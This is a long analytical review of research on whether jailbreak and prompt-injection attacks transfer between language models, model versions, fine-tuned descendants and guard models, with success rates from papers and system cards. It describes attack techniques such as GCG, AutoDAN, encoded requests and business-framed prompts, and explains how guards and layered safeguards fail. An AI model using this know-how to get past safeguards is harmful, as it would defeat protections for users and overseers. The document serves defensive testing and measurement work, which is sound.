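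The similarity between two models may explain some of what strength and robustness don't. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested this in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* on 20 open-weight Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters.

They applied 33 jailbreak methods to each of 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 inputs, and collected ten answers to each input from every model. A judge model scored each answer from 0, for a harmless or irrelevant reply, to 1, for one that fully helped with the harmful request. They measured an attack's strength on a model by the average of its ten scores and its success by the highest, counting 0.5 or more as successful. This definition of success is generous, since one harmful answer in ten is enough.

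The measure of similarity used no harmful inputs. A language model turns a prompt into long lists of numbers, called representations, as it processes it. Angell and colleagues took 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded each model's representation of each prompt, about 80% of the way through the model's layers. For every prompt they then found the 100 others with the closest representations in that model. These links form a nearest-neighbour graph, and the similarity of two models is

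similarity = links present in both graphs ÷ links present in either graph

If two models share 50 of each prompt's 100 neighbours, their similarity is 50/150, or 0.33. Unrelated graphs would share about one neighbour in 100. The method compares only which prompts are close together, so it works even when the two models' representations have different lengths.

The researchers measured transfer by how well an attack's strength on one model predicted its success on another, using a statistic called the AUROC. Given a random attack that succeeded on the second model and a random one that failed, the AUROC is the chance that the successful attack was stronger on the first model. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

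In this sample, pairs of very similar models never had a low AUROC, but some pairs with low similarity also had a high AUROC. High similarity was therefore enough for good prediction but not necessary. To test whether similarity causes transfer, Angell and colleagues trained models to imitate the harmless answers of a model from another family. This made their representations more similar to that model's and increased the transfer of attacks between them.

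The single scale implies that attacks rank in roughly the same order on all models. If that were the whole explanation, the AUROC should be high for every pair, whether or not the models were similar. But poor measurement could lower it for some pairs. On a very robust model, most attacks score close to 0, so their order is mostly noise. Also, some of the 33 methods encode the request, and a small model may fail to produce a harmful answer because it can't decode the text. The order of attacks would then differ between small and large models for reasons unrelated to safety.

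The relationship was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters, which Angell and colleagues take as a sign that it strengthens with model size. But only six of the 20 models are that large, which makes just 15 pairs. Three of the six are versions of Llama with 70 billion parameters, so a few closely related models could account for much of the trend.

The effect of similarity is hard to separate from the effect of family in the full sample too. Of its 190 pairs, 57 are of models from the same family, and these probably include many of the most similar pairs. Analyzing only the 133 pairs from different families would show whether similarity predicts transfer beyond family membership. Angell and colleagues also chose the layer at 80% depth because it predicted transfer best, so the relationship may be weaker in models they didn't use to choose it.

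The AUROC measures how well an attack's strength on the source model predicts whether it transfers, not how often attacks transfer. Suppose 1,000 attacks beat the source and only the ten strongest also beat the target. The AUROC could be close to 1 although the transfer rate is 1%. If 90% of the attacks beat the target regardless of their strength on the source, the transfer rate is high but the AUROC is 0.5.

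Angell and colleagues also averaged the AUROC over both directions for each pair of models, and their similarity measure is the same in both directions, so their analysis can't explain why transfer is one-way. Differences in robustness are still the simplest explanation for that, though similarity may help explain which attacks two models share.

### Earlier explanations from image classifiers

Researchers studied transfer in image classifiers long before chat models were common. They used adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes, often invisible to people, that make a classifier give the wrong answer. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) described these inputs as filling large connected regions and transferring where two models' regions overlap. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) related transfer to how vulnerable the target is, how closely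 the source aligns with it, and how stable the source is as a basis for developing attacks. The first two factors correspond roughly to robustness and similarity in chat models.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) offers a reason why separately trained models share weaknesses. Image collections contain faint patterns that help a classifier find the right answer but are easy to disturb. Models trained on similar data learn many of the same patterns, so a change that disturbs them can fool several models.

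Ilyas and colleagues altered images slightly so that a classifier labelled a dog as a cat, for example, while people still saw a dog. They gave each altered image the classifier's wrong label and trained a new model on these images. The new model did well on ordinary, correctly labelled images, so the small changes must have contained patterns that are useful for recognition.

Later work didn't settle on one theory. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) found no consensus on how to choose a source model whose attacks transfer well. *RobustBlack* (2024) reports that using robust source models made attacks less effective against ordinary classifiers, the opposite of the pattern in chat models and agents. If models differed only in how robust they are, attacks developed on robust classifiers should have been the strongest. A robust classifier probably relies less on the fragile patterns,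 so attacks developed on it exploit them less.

Transfer may also depend on whether an attack changes a model's input or its internal representation of that input. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) considered two networks that give identical outputs for every input but represent the inputs differently inside. Any change to the input has the same effect on both networks, but a change made directly to one network's representation generally does not carry over to the other. If each representation consists of H numbers and the second is a random rotation of the first, the effect that carries over is typically only about 1/√H of the original, or under 2% for 4,096 numbers.

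Their experiments agreed with the theory. Changes to internal representations mostly failed to transfer unless the models' representations were closely aligned, while attacks written as text could transfer. They also found some sign that attacks transferred better between image-and-text models built on the same language model. Because every chat model reads the same text, this helps explain why written attacks can transfer between different companies' models, but not which ones will.

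### Predicting susceptibility from ordinary answers

Testers can't inspect the representations of most commercial models, but they can compare the models' answers. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (Helm, Liu and Yang, 2026) did this for 82 models from 24 providers. The researchers sent every model the same prompts, converted each answer into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and used the differences between these lists to place the models on a map, with similar models close together. They could then estimate a new model's attack success rate from the known rates of its neighbours.

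They used 79 of the models for prediction, repeatedly building the predictor on 50 and testing it on the other 29. With five prompts per new model, the Rasch model's estimate of the overall success rate was off by 12.5 percentage points on average. Combining it with the map and the raw results on the five prompts reduced the error to 10.8 points. Similarity between models therefore adds some information, but most of the predictive accuracy comes from the single scale.

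The map is useful mainly when the tester can send very few prompts. Adding it to a simple count of successful attacks reduced the error by about 5 points with five prompts, but by only 0.3 points with 50.

Harmless prompts worked about as well as a typical category of harmful ones, so a tester could roughly estimate a model's susceptibility without attacking it if others had already attacked similar models. In these figures, an attack counted as successful if the answer had at least ten characters and contained none of 30 refusal phrases. The map may therefore partly reflect how models phrase their refusals, though a language-model judge gave similar rankings.

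With as few as five prompts, combining the map with the count also predicted better than the average success rate of other models from the same provider. This comparison somewhat favours the map, because Helm and colleagues had to use the average of all models when a provider had only one model. They predicted each model's overall success rate, not whether a particular attack would transfer.

In another experiment, they tested a small version of Google's Gemma 3 with 100 different system prompts. The attack success rate ranged from 22% to 80%, depending on the prompt. On the logit scale, that is a difference of 2.6, compared with 1.7 between the overall failure rates of GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 in the TRAP tests. The robustness in the equation therefore depends on the system prompt as well as the model, and a developer may change it as much by rewriting the shop assistant's system prompt as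 by switching to another company's model.

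## Do weaknesses survive from one version of a model to the next?

The model behind the shop assistant can change while its name stays almost the same. The developer may move to a new release, for example from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro. The company that runs the model may update the service without announcing it, so the old name leads to a different model or different settings. Someone may create a descendant of a released model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further for a particular task. Many models can also run with reasoning on or off.

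In each case, a tester with a list of attacks that worked on the old version needs to know whether they are likely to work on the new one.

### New releases

In the 2026 competition's re-run, 45% of the attacks succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% against Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison is slightly biased against Gemini 2.5 Pro, because the set includes attacks chosen for having already succeeded against it and none chosen that way for Gemini 3 Pro. By the earlier estimate, leaving those attacks out would lower Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate by only about two points, so they explain little of the 29-point gap.

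The 16% is a success rate per attack, and an attacker who kept trying would be more likely to succeed. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports rates as high as 92% for models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 on another Gray Swan benchmark, apparently with repeated attempts.

The 2025 competition showed less sign of progress. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had similar patterns of vulnerability, as did GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 is roughly ten times as large as GPT-4o but not proportionally more robust. These results fit with weaknesses surviving a new release, but they would also fit if models differed only in overall robustness and strong attacks beat both versions.

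*JailMeter* (2026) tested 11 jailbreak methods on four Llama and eight GPT models. Newer models failed less often, most clearly when compared with older models in the same family. Some small models also had low failure rates, because they couldn't follow the attacks' complicated instructions well enough to produce anything harmful. A developer who moves to a smaller new version could mistake this for better safety.

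### Two versions with the same failure rates

Overall rates don't show whether the same attacks still work. To find out, a tester gives every attack to both versions and counts the four possible outcomes in a paired table. Dziemian and colleagues published no such table for the two Gemini models. Here are two invented ones, each for 100 attacks, that both match the published rates:

| Outcome | Table 1 | Table 2 |
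|---|---|---|
| Both versions fail | 15 | 4 |
| Only the old version fails | 30 | 41 |
| Only the new version fails | 1 | 12 |
| Neither fails | 54 | 43 |
| All failures of the old version | 45 | 45 |
| All failures of the new version | 16 | 16 |

In Table 1, a third of the attacks that beat the old version also beat the new one, and almost no other attacks do. In Table 2, only 4 of the 45 attacks that beat the old version still work, but 12 of the new version's 16 failures come from attacks that the old version withstood.

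Suppose a developer saved only the 45 successful attacks and ran them on the new version. It would fail on 33% of them in the first case and 9% in the second. The second new version would look much safer, although both fail on 16 of the full 100 attacks.

Based on the published totals, at most 36% of the attacks that worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro in the re-run can also have worked on Gemini 3 Pro, because about 1,206 attacks worked on the older model and about 429 on the newer one.

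Chance also affects a paired table if each version gets each attack only once. Suppose the developer sends the 1,000 messages from the earlier example twice to the same unchanged assistant. It will fail on about 66 both times, about 59 only the first time and about 59 only the second time. Anyone who mistook the second run for a test of a new version would conclude that the developer had fixed 59 weaknesses and introduced 59 others.

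Swings like this are common. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) scored ten answers per prompt, and for nearly one prompt in five the scores ranged from the lowest possible to the highest. A tester therefore also needs to run the old version twice to see how many outcomes change when the model stays the same.

### Why a new version may do better

A new version that fails less often may be more robust in general, which should help against unfamiliar attacks too. Its developer may instead have trained it on the known attacks or close copies of them, which may help mainly against those attacks. It may also be that the model is no better and the developer has changed the safeguards around it. In that case, the improvement should disappear when the tester switches the safeguards off.

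Training on known attacks could plausibly explain Gemini's improvement, because the competition's organisers share with each lab the attacks that beat its models, to support work on robustness. Dziemian and colleagues don't say whether Google had any of these attacks before it finished Gemini 3 Pro. They had asked vendors to switch off extra filters, so a change in safeguards is a less likely explanation.

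A comparison of Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5 suggests a narrower improvement. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) searched each model for universal jailbreaks, which work on many harmful requests. Expert-guided search found ten in biology for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5. In the other four subject areas, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more. Better general robustness should have lowered those counts too, so training or filtering aimed at biology seems a more likely explanation. The count of zero also depends on the search method, since expert-guided search found roughly ten times as many jailbreaks as random search.

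Safeguards outside the model can change a lot between versions. In the system card for GPT-5.6, the developer's report on the model's tests and risks, OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for previous models. A tester who re-ran old cyber attacks through the ordinary service could see far fewer successes even if the model itself had not improved.

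Safeguards can also make a new version look worse. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) describes classifiers that pass some requests to an older model, usually Claude Opus 4.8, to answer instead. In a test of coding agents, hidden instructions succeeded in 9.26% of attempts on Fable 5.1. But Opus 4.8 had answered 95% of the requests, and every success was against it, so the 9.26% is essentially Opus 4.8's score. Fable 5.1 withstood the attack in all 369 requests it answered itself, though those may have been easier, since the classifiers don't choose requests at random.

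The same safeguard probably also changed Claude Opus 5's score. In Anthropic's July 2026 system card for that model, Opus 5 failed in 0.56% of attempts in the coding test. In the September card, with the fallback switched on and Opus 4.8 answering 57% of the requests, the rate was 2.68%. Claude Sonnet 5, which passed no requests to Opus 4.8 in this test, stayed at about 0.3%.

### What fresh attacks add

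Stored attacks test a new version only for weaknesses that someone has already found in another model. If the new version has weaknesses of its own, testers are more likely to find them with attacks developed against it.

Even a better attacker can change the picture completely. Gray Swan trained the attacker in Anthropic's coding test on earlier Claude models and ran it unchanged on the newer ones. It then built a stronger attacker, which it trained for longer on more varied attacks. These are the results with reasoning on:

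| Defender | Older attacker | Stronger attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% |

Opus 5 looked much more robust than Fable 5 against the older attacker, but did slightly worse against the stronger one. The fallback complicates this comparison too, because all the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 were again against the fallback model, Opus 4.8, while Opus 5 and Fable 5 also failed on requests they answered themselves.

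Anthropic considers the stronger attacker a stress test rather than a forecast of real attacks, because Gray Swan trained it on the same 40 scenarios used in the test and gave it 200 attempts at each. Even so, the older attacker's low success rates were a poor guide to how often a better one could succeed.

To compare two versions fairly, testers would have to put the same effort into developing fresh attacks against each. If they develop fresh attacks only against the new version, it may look worse just because those attacks were tailored to it.

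### What the 2026 system cards compare

Anthropic's two cards contain the most detailed comparisons. For the July card, testers ran 1,130 stored attacks from Gray Swan's competitions on several models. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against Opus 5. For OpenAI's models, the rates were 20.8% for GPT-5.5 and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The similar OpenAI rates could mean that most weaknesses remained, or that many were fixed and about as many new ones appeared. The card has no paired results for either company's models.

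By September, the set had grown to 1,804 attacks, and the rate for Opus 5 was 4.8%, up from 2.0% in July. The attacks had changed and the fallback was on, so figures from the two cards aren't comparable. For example, comparing Fable 5's 6.5% in September with Opus 4.8's 5.5% in July could wrongly suggest that resistance to attacks had declined.

Maple and colleagues give a similar warning about their own benchmark. Jailbreaks raised the rate of unsafe answers by 19.8 percentage points in version 0.5 and by 7.57 in version 1.0, but the models, requests, attacks and judges all changed between the two versions.

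The September card leaves out models that competitors had attacked, because many of the attacks were fitted to those models. This avoids the selection effect but also removes some older versions that a reader would need for comparison.

A test of browser agents has a similar gap. Testers developed attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 and then tried them on newer models. The attacks succeeded in 2.09% of attempts on Opus 5 and 2.64% on Fable 5.1. The card doesn't report how often they succeeded when re-run on Opus 4.7, so readers can't tell what share of the weaknesses that could be exploited reliably in that model survived in the newer ones.

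Opus 4.8, the fallback model, handled 11% of the 1,100 attempts on Fable 5.1 and accounted for 20 of the 29 successful attacks. About 17% of the attempts it handled succeeded, compared with about 1% of those that Fable 5.1 handled alone. More of Opus 4.7's weaknesses may therefore have survived in the next Opus version than in Fable 5.1, but the comparison is rough because the classifiers decided which attempts each model received.

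Other developers' published comparisons are harder to use. VentureBeat's comparison of safety documents from spring 2026 lists a single score on known attacks for GPT-5.5 and no published prompt-injection benchmark for Google's Gemini 3 models. OpenAI's test covers connectors, which link a model to outside services. NeuralTrust, a security vendor, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored a perfect 1.000 on it, so no later version can score higher. Anthropic stopped using an older set of stored attacks for much the same reason.

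OpenAI also tests its models with GPT-Red, its own automated attacker. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, the three variants of GPT-5.6. Gray Swan's stored attacks produced the reverse order, with success rates within 15 attempts of 20.0% against Sol, 30.4% against Terra and 43.9% against Luna. Because the ranking can depend on the test, a small difference between two releases on a single test is weak evidence of progress.

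OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra resists prompt injection significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In its safety overview, OpenAI also says Astra gives safer answers to challenging requests from real use and human red teaming. If OpenAI chose those requests because earlier models had handled them badly, the comparison put the older model at a disadvantage.

### Reasoning on or off

In the competition's re-run, Kimi K2 failed 30% of the time with reasoning and 35% without. This gap may slightly understate the benefit of reasoning, because 211 of the attacks were chosen for having succeeded against the reasoning version and none for having succeeded against the other. But Dziemian and colleagues treat the two versions as separate models, so they may also differ in training.

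In the 2025 competition, reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet marginally more robust and made almost no difference to o3-mini. Anthropic's tests show that the direction can depend on what the agent is doing:

| Defender and test | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, coding | 7.03% | 17.44% |
| Opus 4.8, computer use | 7.14% | 6.21% |
| Opus 4.8, browser | 31.5% | 17.8% |
| Sonnet 5, coding, stronger attacker | 19.47% | 40.30% |
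| Opus 5, coding, stronger attacker | 90.93% | 84.94% |

Reasoning more than halved Opus 4.8's failure rate in coding but raised it by about three-quarters in the browser. A tester who measured the effect in only one of these settings would be wrong to assume it held in the other.

A changed default setting also made some of these measurements wrong. Anthropic's service had begun to turn reasoning on for its latest models unless the user specified otherwise, so Gray Swan's runs "without thinking" on Claude 5 models had used reasoning. The July card contains the mislabelled figures, and the September card corrects them. For Opus 5 in the computer-use test, the July rates were 0.54% with reasoning and 0.39% supposedly without it, which suggested that reasoning had no effect. The corrected rates were 0.18% and 3.57%, which suggest a large benefit from reasoning, though the test had only 14 scenarios.

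### Fine-tuned descendants

Fine-tuning usually changes a model less than a new release does, so more weaknesses should survive it. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) developed jailbreaks on several publicly released models and tried them on five fine-tuned variants of each. The jailbreaks worked significantly better on variants of the model used to develop them than on variants of unrelated models.

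This is good evidence of inheritance, because each released model served as the parent in some comparisons and as the unrelated model in others. If a parent's attacks were simply strong, they would have succeeded often against every model's variants. Tan and colleagues could also use the parent's internal representations alone to predict which attacks would work on its descendants, so at least part of the shared weakness existed before fine-tuning.

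Their success rate is the share of all attacks, including those that failed on the parent, that beat both parent and descendant. If 80 of 100 attacks beat the parent and 40 of those also beat the descendant, they would report 40%, while the transfer rate used so far would be 50%. They developed the attacks with full access to the parent's parameters. Such attacks may fit one model's internals closely, so the advantage of a shared parent could be smaller for attacks in ordinary language.

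Attacks that work on an open-weight model are therefore a useful warning about a shop assistant fine-tuned from it, even if nobody has tested the assistant itself. If the developer fixes a weakness in the model's next release, the assistant keeps that weakness until someone rebuilds the assistant from the new release or fixes the weakness separately.

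## Do weaknesses transfer between separate guard models?

The shop's developer can also keep the assistant and replace only the guard model that screens its messages. Results from chat models may not apply here, because a guard model labels messages instead of replying to them. Developers often make a guard model by fine-tuning a language model on labelled examples, so what it treats as harmful depends on a fairly narrow set of examples.

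A guard can fail by missing a harmful message or by blocking a harmless one, such as a customer's question about kitchen knives. A guard that blocked every message would miss no attacks, so the rate of missed attacks means little without the rate of false alarms.

On unfamiliar data, a guard model can miss more malicious prompts and block more harmless ones. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 defences, including small classifiers trained for the study. The most accurate of these classifiers caught 96% of malicious prompts from the collections used in its training and 91% of those from other collections. Its published precision implies that the share of harmless prompts it blocked rose from about 0.4% to 2.9% on the other collections.

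### Ten guards on public and new prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, November 2025) tested ten guards on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones, and found a larger drop. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate guard overall, fell from 91.0% accuracy on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B lost only 6.5 percentage points.

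These accuracies mix the two kinds of failure. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the new ones, so a lenient guard scored well on the public set just by letting things through. Each guard's overall accuracy on harmless prompts allows a rough estimate of how many harmful prompts it caught in each set:

| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts caught, public (estimate) | Harmful prompts caught, new (estimate) |
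|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 30% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84% | 38% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 83% | 44% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 59% | 50% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50% | 49% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% |

LlamaGuard-3-8B's drop of 26 points shrinks to about 3, while Qwen3Guard's remains about 60.

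Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's steady score is a poor reason to choose it. It correctly classified only half of the harmful prompts in either set and 66% of the harmless ones. Young also reports that it let 12.5% of harmful prompts through, so most of its errors on harmful prompts were apparently outputs that the scoring program couldn't read as a verdict. In 11.1% of cases, it answered the prompt instead of classifying it.

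Young suspects that Qwen3Guard overfitted, meaning it learned patterns specific to the public collections, and that its training data may even have included some of their prompts. But the new prompts may also be harder. Many use styles expected to succeed, presenting a request as business or research, and some look harmless out of context, such as one in which a supposed supplier asks how to get access to a database. No guard in the table caught more than about half of the new prompts.

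If the new prompts were simply harder, the guards should rank in roughly the same order on both sets. But WildGuard and Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B, which were about as accurate as Qwen3Guard on harmless prompts, caught fewer harmful prompts than Qwen3Guard in the public set and more in the new one. This reversal is consistent with Qwen3Guard having overfitted to the public prompts, though it may instead be especially weak at catching harmful requests framed as business or research. New prompts written in the blunt style of the public ones would help tell these explanations apart, because an overfitted guard should do worse on those too, but the new set has only ten direct requests for something dangerous.

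The results above compare a guard's performance on one test set with its performance on another, not whether a prompt that beats one guard also beats others. On that question, Young found 291 prompts on which at least seven of the ten guards failed. There would have been about 140 if the guards had failed independently at their average rates. Text guards therefore tend to fail on the same prompts, perhaps only because some prompts are hard for any guard.

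### Attacks carried from one guard to another

The most direct test used guards for images. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) altered harmless photographs in ways people would hardly notice to make a guard label them unsafe. They developed the alterations separately against each of four guards, with full access to its parameters, and tried the resulting images on all four. The images triggered false alarms 75.6–85.9% of the time on the guard they were developed against and 0.7–3.7% of the time on the others. Unaltered images almost never triggered one.

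Shi and colleagues attribute the gap to the guards' different vision encoders, the components that turn an image into numbers. The attack alters an image so that one encoder places it closer to unsafe images, but another encoder arranges images differently. Attacks also failed to carry over between LLaVA-Guard and Qwen-Guard, which have a similar overall design. This supports the explanation, but testing it properly would require two guards with the same encoder.

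The result may not apply to text guards, because they all read the same words, as chat models do. The image attack was also fitted very closely to its source model, and it caused false alarms, so it doesn't show how often attacks that hide harm would transfer.

Results for text vary widely, partly because guards disagree about what counts as harmful. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) altered texts to fool four small toxicity classifiers, then tried the altered texts on Llama Guard 2. On a collection of rude and offensive comments, 1.8–3.1% of the successful attacks transferred. On hate speech about demographic groups, 8–15% transferred, or 31–42% counting only the toxic examples.

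The low figure doesn't show that Llama Guard 2 is robust. An attack counted as transferring only if the guard had classified the original text correctly. Llama Guard 2's categories don't cover ordinary rudeness, and it recognised only about 6.5% of the toxic comments in the first collection, so most attacks on toxic comments could not count as transfers.

A high figure can mislead for a similar reason. In *Less Diverse, Less Safe* (2025), prompts developed with Llama 3.1 8B got past four guards about 82% of the time on average, most often past OpenAI's text moderation service. Zizzo and colleagues found that a version of this service caught only 17% of malicious prompts in their main test, so many of the Llama prompts that got past it might have done so without any attack.

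Other tests do suggest shared weaknesses. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) report that attacks developed on one text safeguard pipeline succeeded 33% of the time on a different one. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark of 18 guard models, found that encoding the harmful request reduced the guards' performance most. When judging final responses to such requests, two of the leading guards scored only 35% and 30% on F1, which reflects both missed harm and false alarms.

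### The guard's model and the software around it

A guard usually includes software that determines what to ask the guard model and what to do with its answer. *ACEA* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, September 2026) varied the model and the software separately. An attacker model tried to get chatbots to reveal planted secrets. One guard framework screened messages with word patterns and a language model, and removed confidential data from replies. A minimal framework asked a language model a single yes-or-no question about each message.

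Each framework ran on a large Mistral model and on one roughly forty times smaller. The attack success rates come from thirty rounds per pairing, except that the GPT-4o column averages three such runs:

| Guard framework | Guard's model | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Ministral 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-stage | Large | 0% | 3.3% | 0% |
| Three-stage | Small | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Minimal | Large | 4.4% | 0% | 63.3% |
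| Minimal | Small | 13.3% | 0% | 70.0% |

Shen and colleagues inferred the chatbots' models, named in the column headings, from request logs afterwards. With Ministral 3B, changing the framework changed the result by more than 60 points, while changing the guard's model under the minimal framework changed it by two rounds out of thirty. Shen and colleagues conclude that the framework matters more than the model.

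That holds for this attacker, but a stronger one might have revealed a difference between the large and small models under the three-stage framework. The task also suited that framework, because planted account numbers and codes are easy to find with text patterns, which work the same whichever model the guard uses. For harms without a recognisable format, the guard's performance would depend more on the model.

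When the small model ran the minimal guard for GPT-4o, three runs gave success rates of 20%, 0% and 20%, so most of the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance. The small guard and the weakest chatbot were the same Ministral model. A guard that shares its chatbot's weaknesses should let more successful attacks through, but the gap between 63.3% and 70.0% is too small to show whether this happened.

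### Small draft models as an early warning

If models share weaknesses, a developer can use them for defence. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, May 2026) proposes a way to do this. Before a message reaches the main model, a very small "draft" model writes 20 answers to it. A guard model checks those answers, and the system blocks the message if more than 15% (at least four) are unsafe.

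The draft model doesn't have to fail every time. If an attack gets an unsafe answer from it one time in five, and the answers are independent, at least four of the 20 answers will be unsafe about 59% of the time. A harmless message that gets an unsafe answer one time in a hundred would almost never get four.

Cai and colleagues built attacks against three large models and tried them on six small ones. GCG attacks, which use the source model's parameters to search for effective text, transferred well, at rates of up to 88%, though some small models were much less susceptible. For AutoDAN, which repeatedly varies and recombines the wording of prompts, the highest rate was 53% and most were below 20%.

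The safeguard's benefit followed the same pattern. With OPT-125M as the draft model, it missed an average of 57% fewer GCG attacks than the same guard reading only the prompt. For AutoDAN, the reduction was less than 8%. The safeguard let through 98% of harmless prompts, the same as the ordinary guard. It took 0.4 to 1.4 seconds to detect an attack, whereas waiting for the large model's full answer could take more than five minutes.

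These results don't establish that the large and small models share a weakness. OPT-125M lacks the safety training that chat models get, so it may continue a harmful request whether or not the request contains an attack. The drafts would then reveal a harmful subject that the guard missed in the prompt. Giving the draft models the same requests without the attacks would show how much of the effect comes from the subject alone.

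The distinction matters when attackers know about the safeguard, because they would look for messages that get harmful answers from the large model but harmless ones from the small model, perhaps because the small model can't follow them. Cai and colleagues argue that differences in how the models split text into units would make such attacks difficult, but they didn't test any. The harmless prompts were ordinary writing, reasoning and knowledge tasks, so the false-alarm rate could be higher for legitimate questions on sensitive subjects.

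### Assigning a failure to the model, the guard or both

When a complete system withstands an attack, the outcome alone doesn't identify which part stopped it. Shen and colleagues handle this by sending blocked attacks to the chatbot anyway and scoring the reply without delivering it. For a guard that screens incoming messages, there are four possible outcomes:

| | Model would refuse | Model would comply |
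|---|---|---|
| Guard blocks | Either would have stopped the attack | Only the guard stopped it |
| Guard lets it pass | Only the model stopped it | The system fails |

In one run, the minimal guard had a perfect defence rate although it blocked nothing, because the chatbot itself refused all thirty attacks. A developer who credited the guard and then used it to protect a weaker model would be making a serious mistake.

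The system's failure rate also depends on whether the guard and the model fail on the same messages. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for two safeguards that receive identical inputs. Applied to a guard and a model, it is

system failure rate = g × m + ρ × √(g(1 − g) × m(1 − m))

Here g is the share of attacks the guard misses, m is the share that would succeed against the model without a guard, and ρ is the correlation between the two kinds of failure. If g is 20% and m is 30%, the system fails on 6% of attacks when the failures are uncorrelated and on about 15% when ρ is 0.5. The extra 9 points come from the correlation, since the guard and the model each fail as often as before.

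A tester can't estimate ρ by attacking the guard and the model separately. The same harmful request may get past each one in a different wording that the other would have stopped. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked seven safeguards separately and compared which requests succeeded. As a baseline, they ran the same attack twice on a model with no safeguards, and the two runs' successes had a correlation of 0.62. No pair of safeguards clearly exceeded that. Much of the overlap arose because some requests were easier to get answered whatever the safeguard.

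The assembled system also did worse than predicted from its separate parts. Attacks succeeded more often than predicted in every comparison precise enough to tell, and the system refused 83% of harmless requests, compared with a predicted 60%. How well the guard model worked depended on the attack. It cut one attack's success rate from 74% to 3%, but a second attack, using a thirtieth of the search effort, still succeeded 19% of the time.

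If the shop replaces its assistant's model and keeps the guard, the guard's verdicts on a fixed set of incoming messages remain valid, because the guard receives the same text. Its verdicts on replies no longer apply, because the new model writes different replies. A false alarm comes from whichever part refused the harmless request. Both parts have to fail for an attack on the whole system to succeed, so when the model changes, only the guard's failure to stop the incoming message is certain to remain.

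## How should a test be designed if its result is meant to hold for other models?

When the shop's developer runs safety tests on a possible new model for the assistant, the results might support several different claims. The most modest is that the model fails these particular tests. The developer would probably rather know whether it is safer than the current model, or whether an attacker of a given strength could get the discount code out of it. These claims need different tests:

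| Claim | Suitable test | What would undermine the claim |
|---|---|---|
| This defender fails these tests | A fixed set from any source, with repeats | A judge that mistakes harmless replies for breaches |
| This defender is safer than that one | The same goals for both, no selection on either one's failures, and equal adaptive effort against each | Tests fitted to one of them, or a judge that makes different errors on each |
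| No attacker of a stated strength will succeed | Adaptive attackers with stated access, ability and number of attempts | A better attacker with the same resources |

The claim about attackers is the hardest to support, because a test covers only the attackers someone has tried. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) at least describes its attacker precisely, as a Gemma 4 model with 31 billion parameters and a budget of ten in each of 30 scenarios. No version of this attacker made the system authorise an action. Taken alone, zero successes in 30 scenarios would be compatible with a true success rate of almost 10%. The paper supports its claim more strongly with a proof about the system's design, which doesn't depend on how good the attacker is.

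### When two success rates are comparable

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. That probability depends on what counts as success, which harmful goals the attacker might have, and the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's knowledge and number of attempts. A comparison of two rates is meaningful if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing ("conceptual coherence") and each rate estimates its probability accurately ("measurement validity"). A medical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one would lack conceptual coherence, regardless of the number of patients.

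Their main example is an earlier study by Huang and colleagues, which reported success rates of 89% for its own attack on a Llama 2 model and 31% for GCG, an established method. For GCG, the researchers generated one reply per harmful request. For their own method, they generated 392 replies per request by varying settings such as temperature, then had a scoring model pick the one most likely to count as a success. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. Because the 89% is based on replies selected from 392 tries and the 31% on single tries, the gap can't show which method is better.

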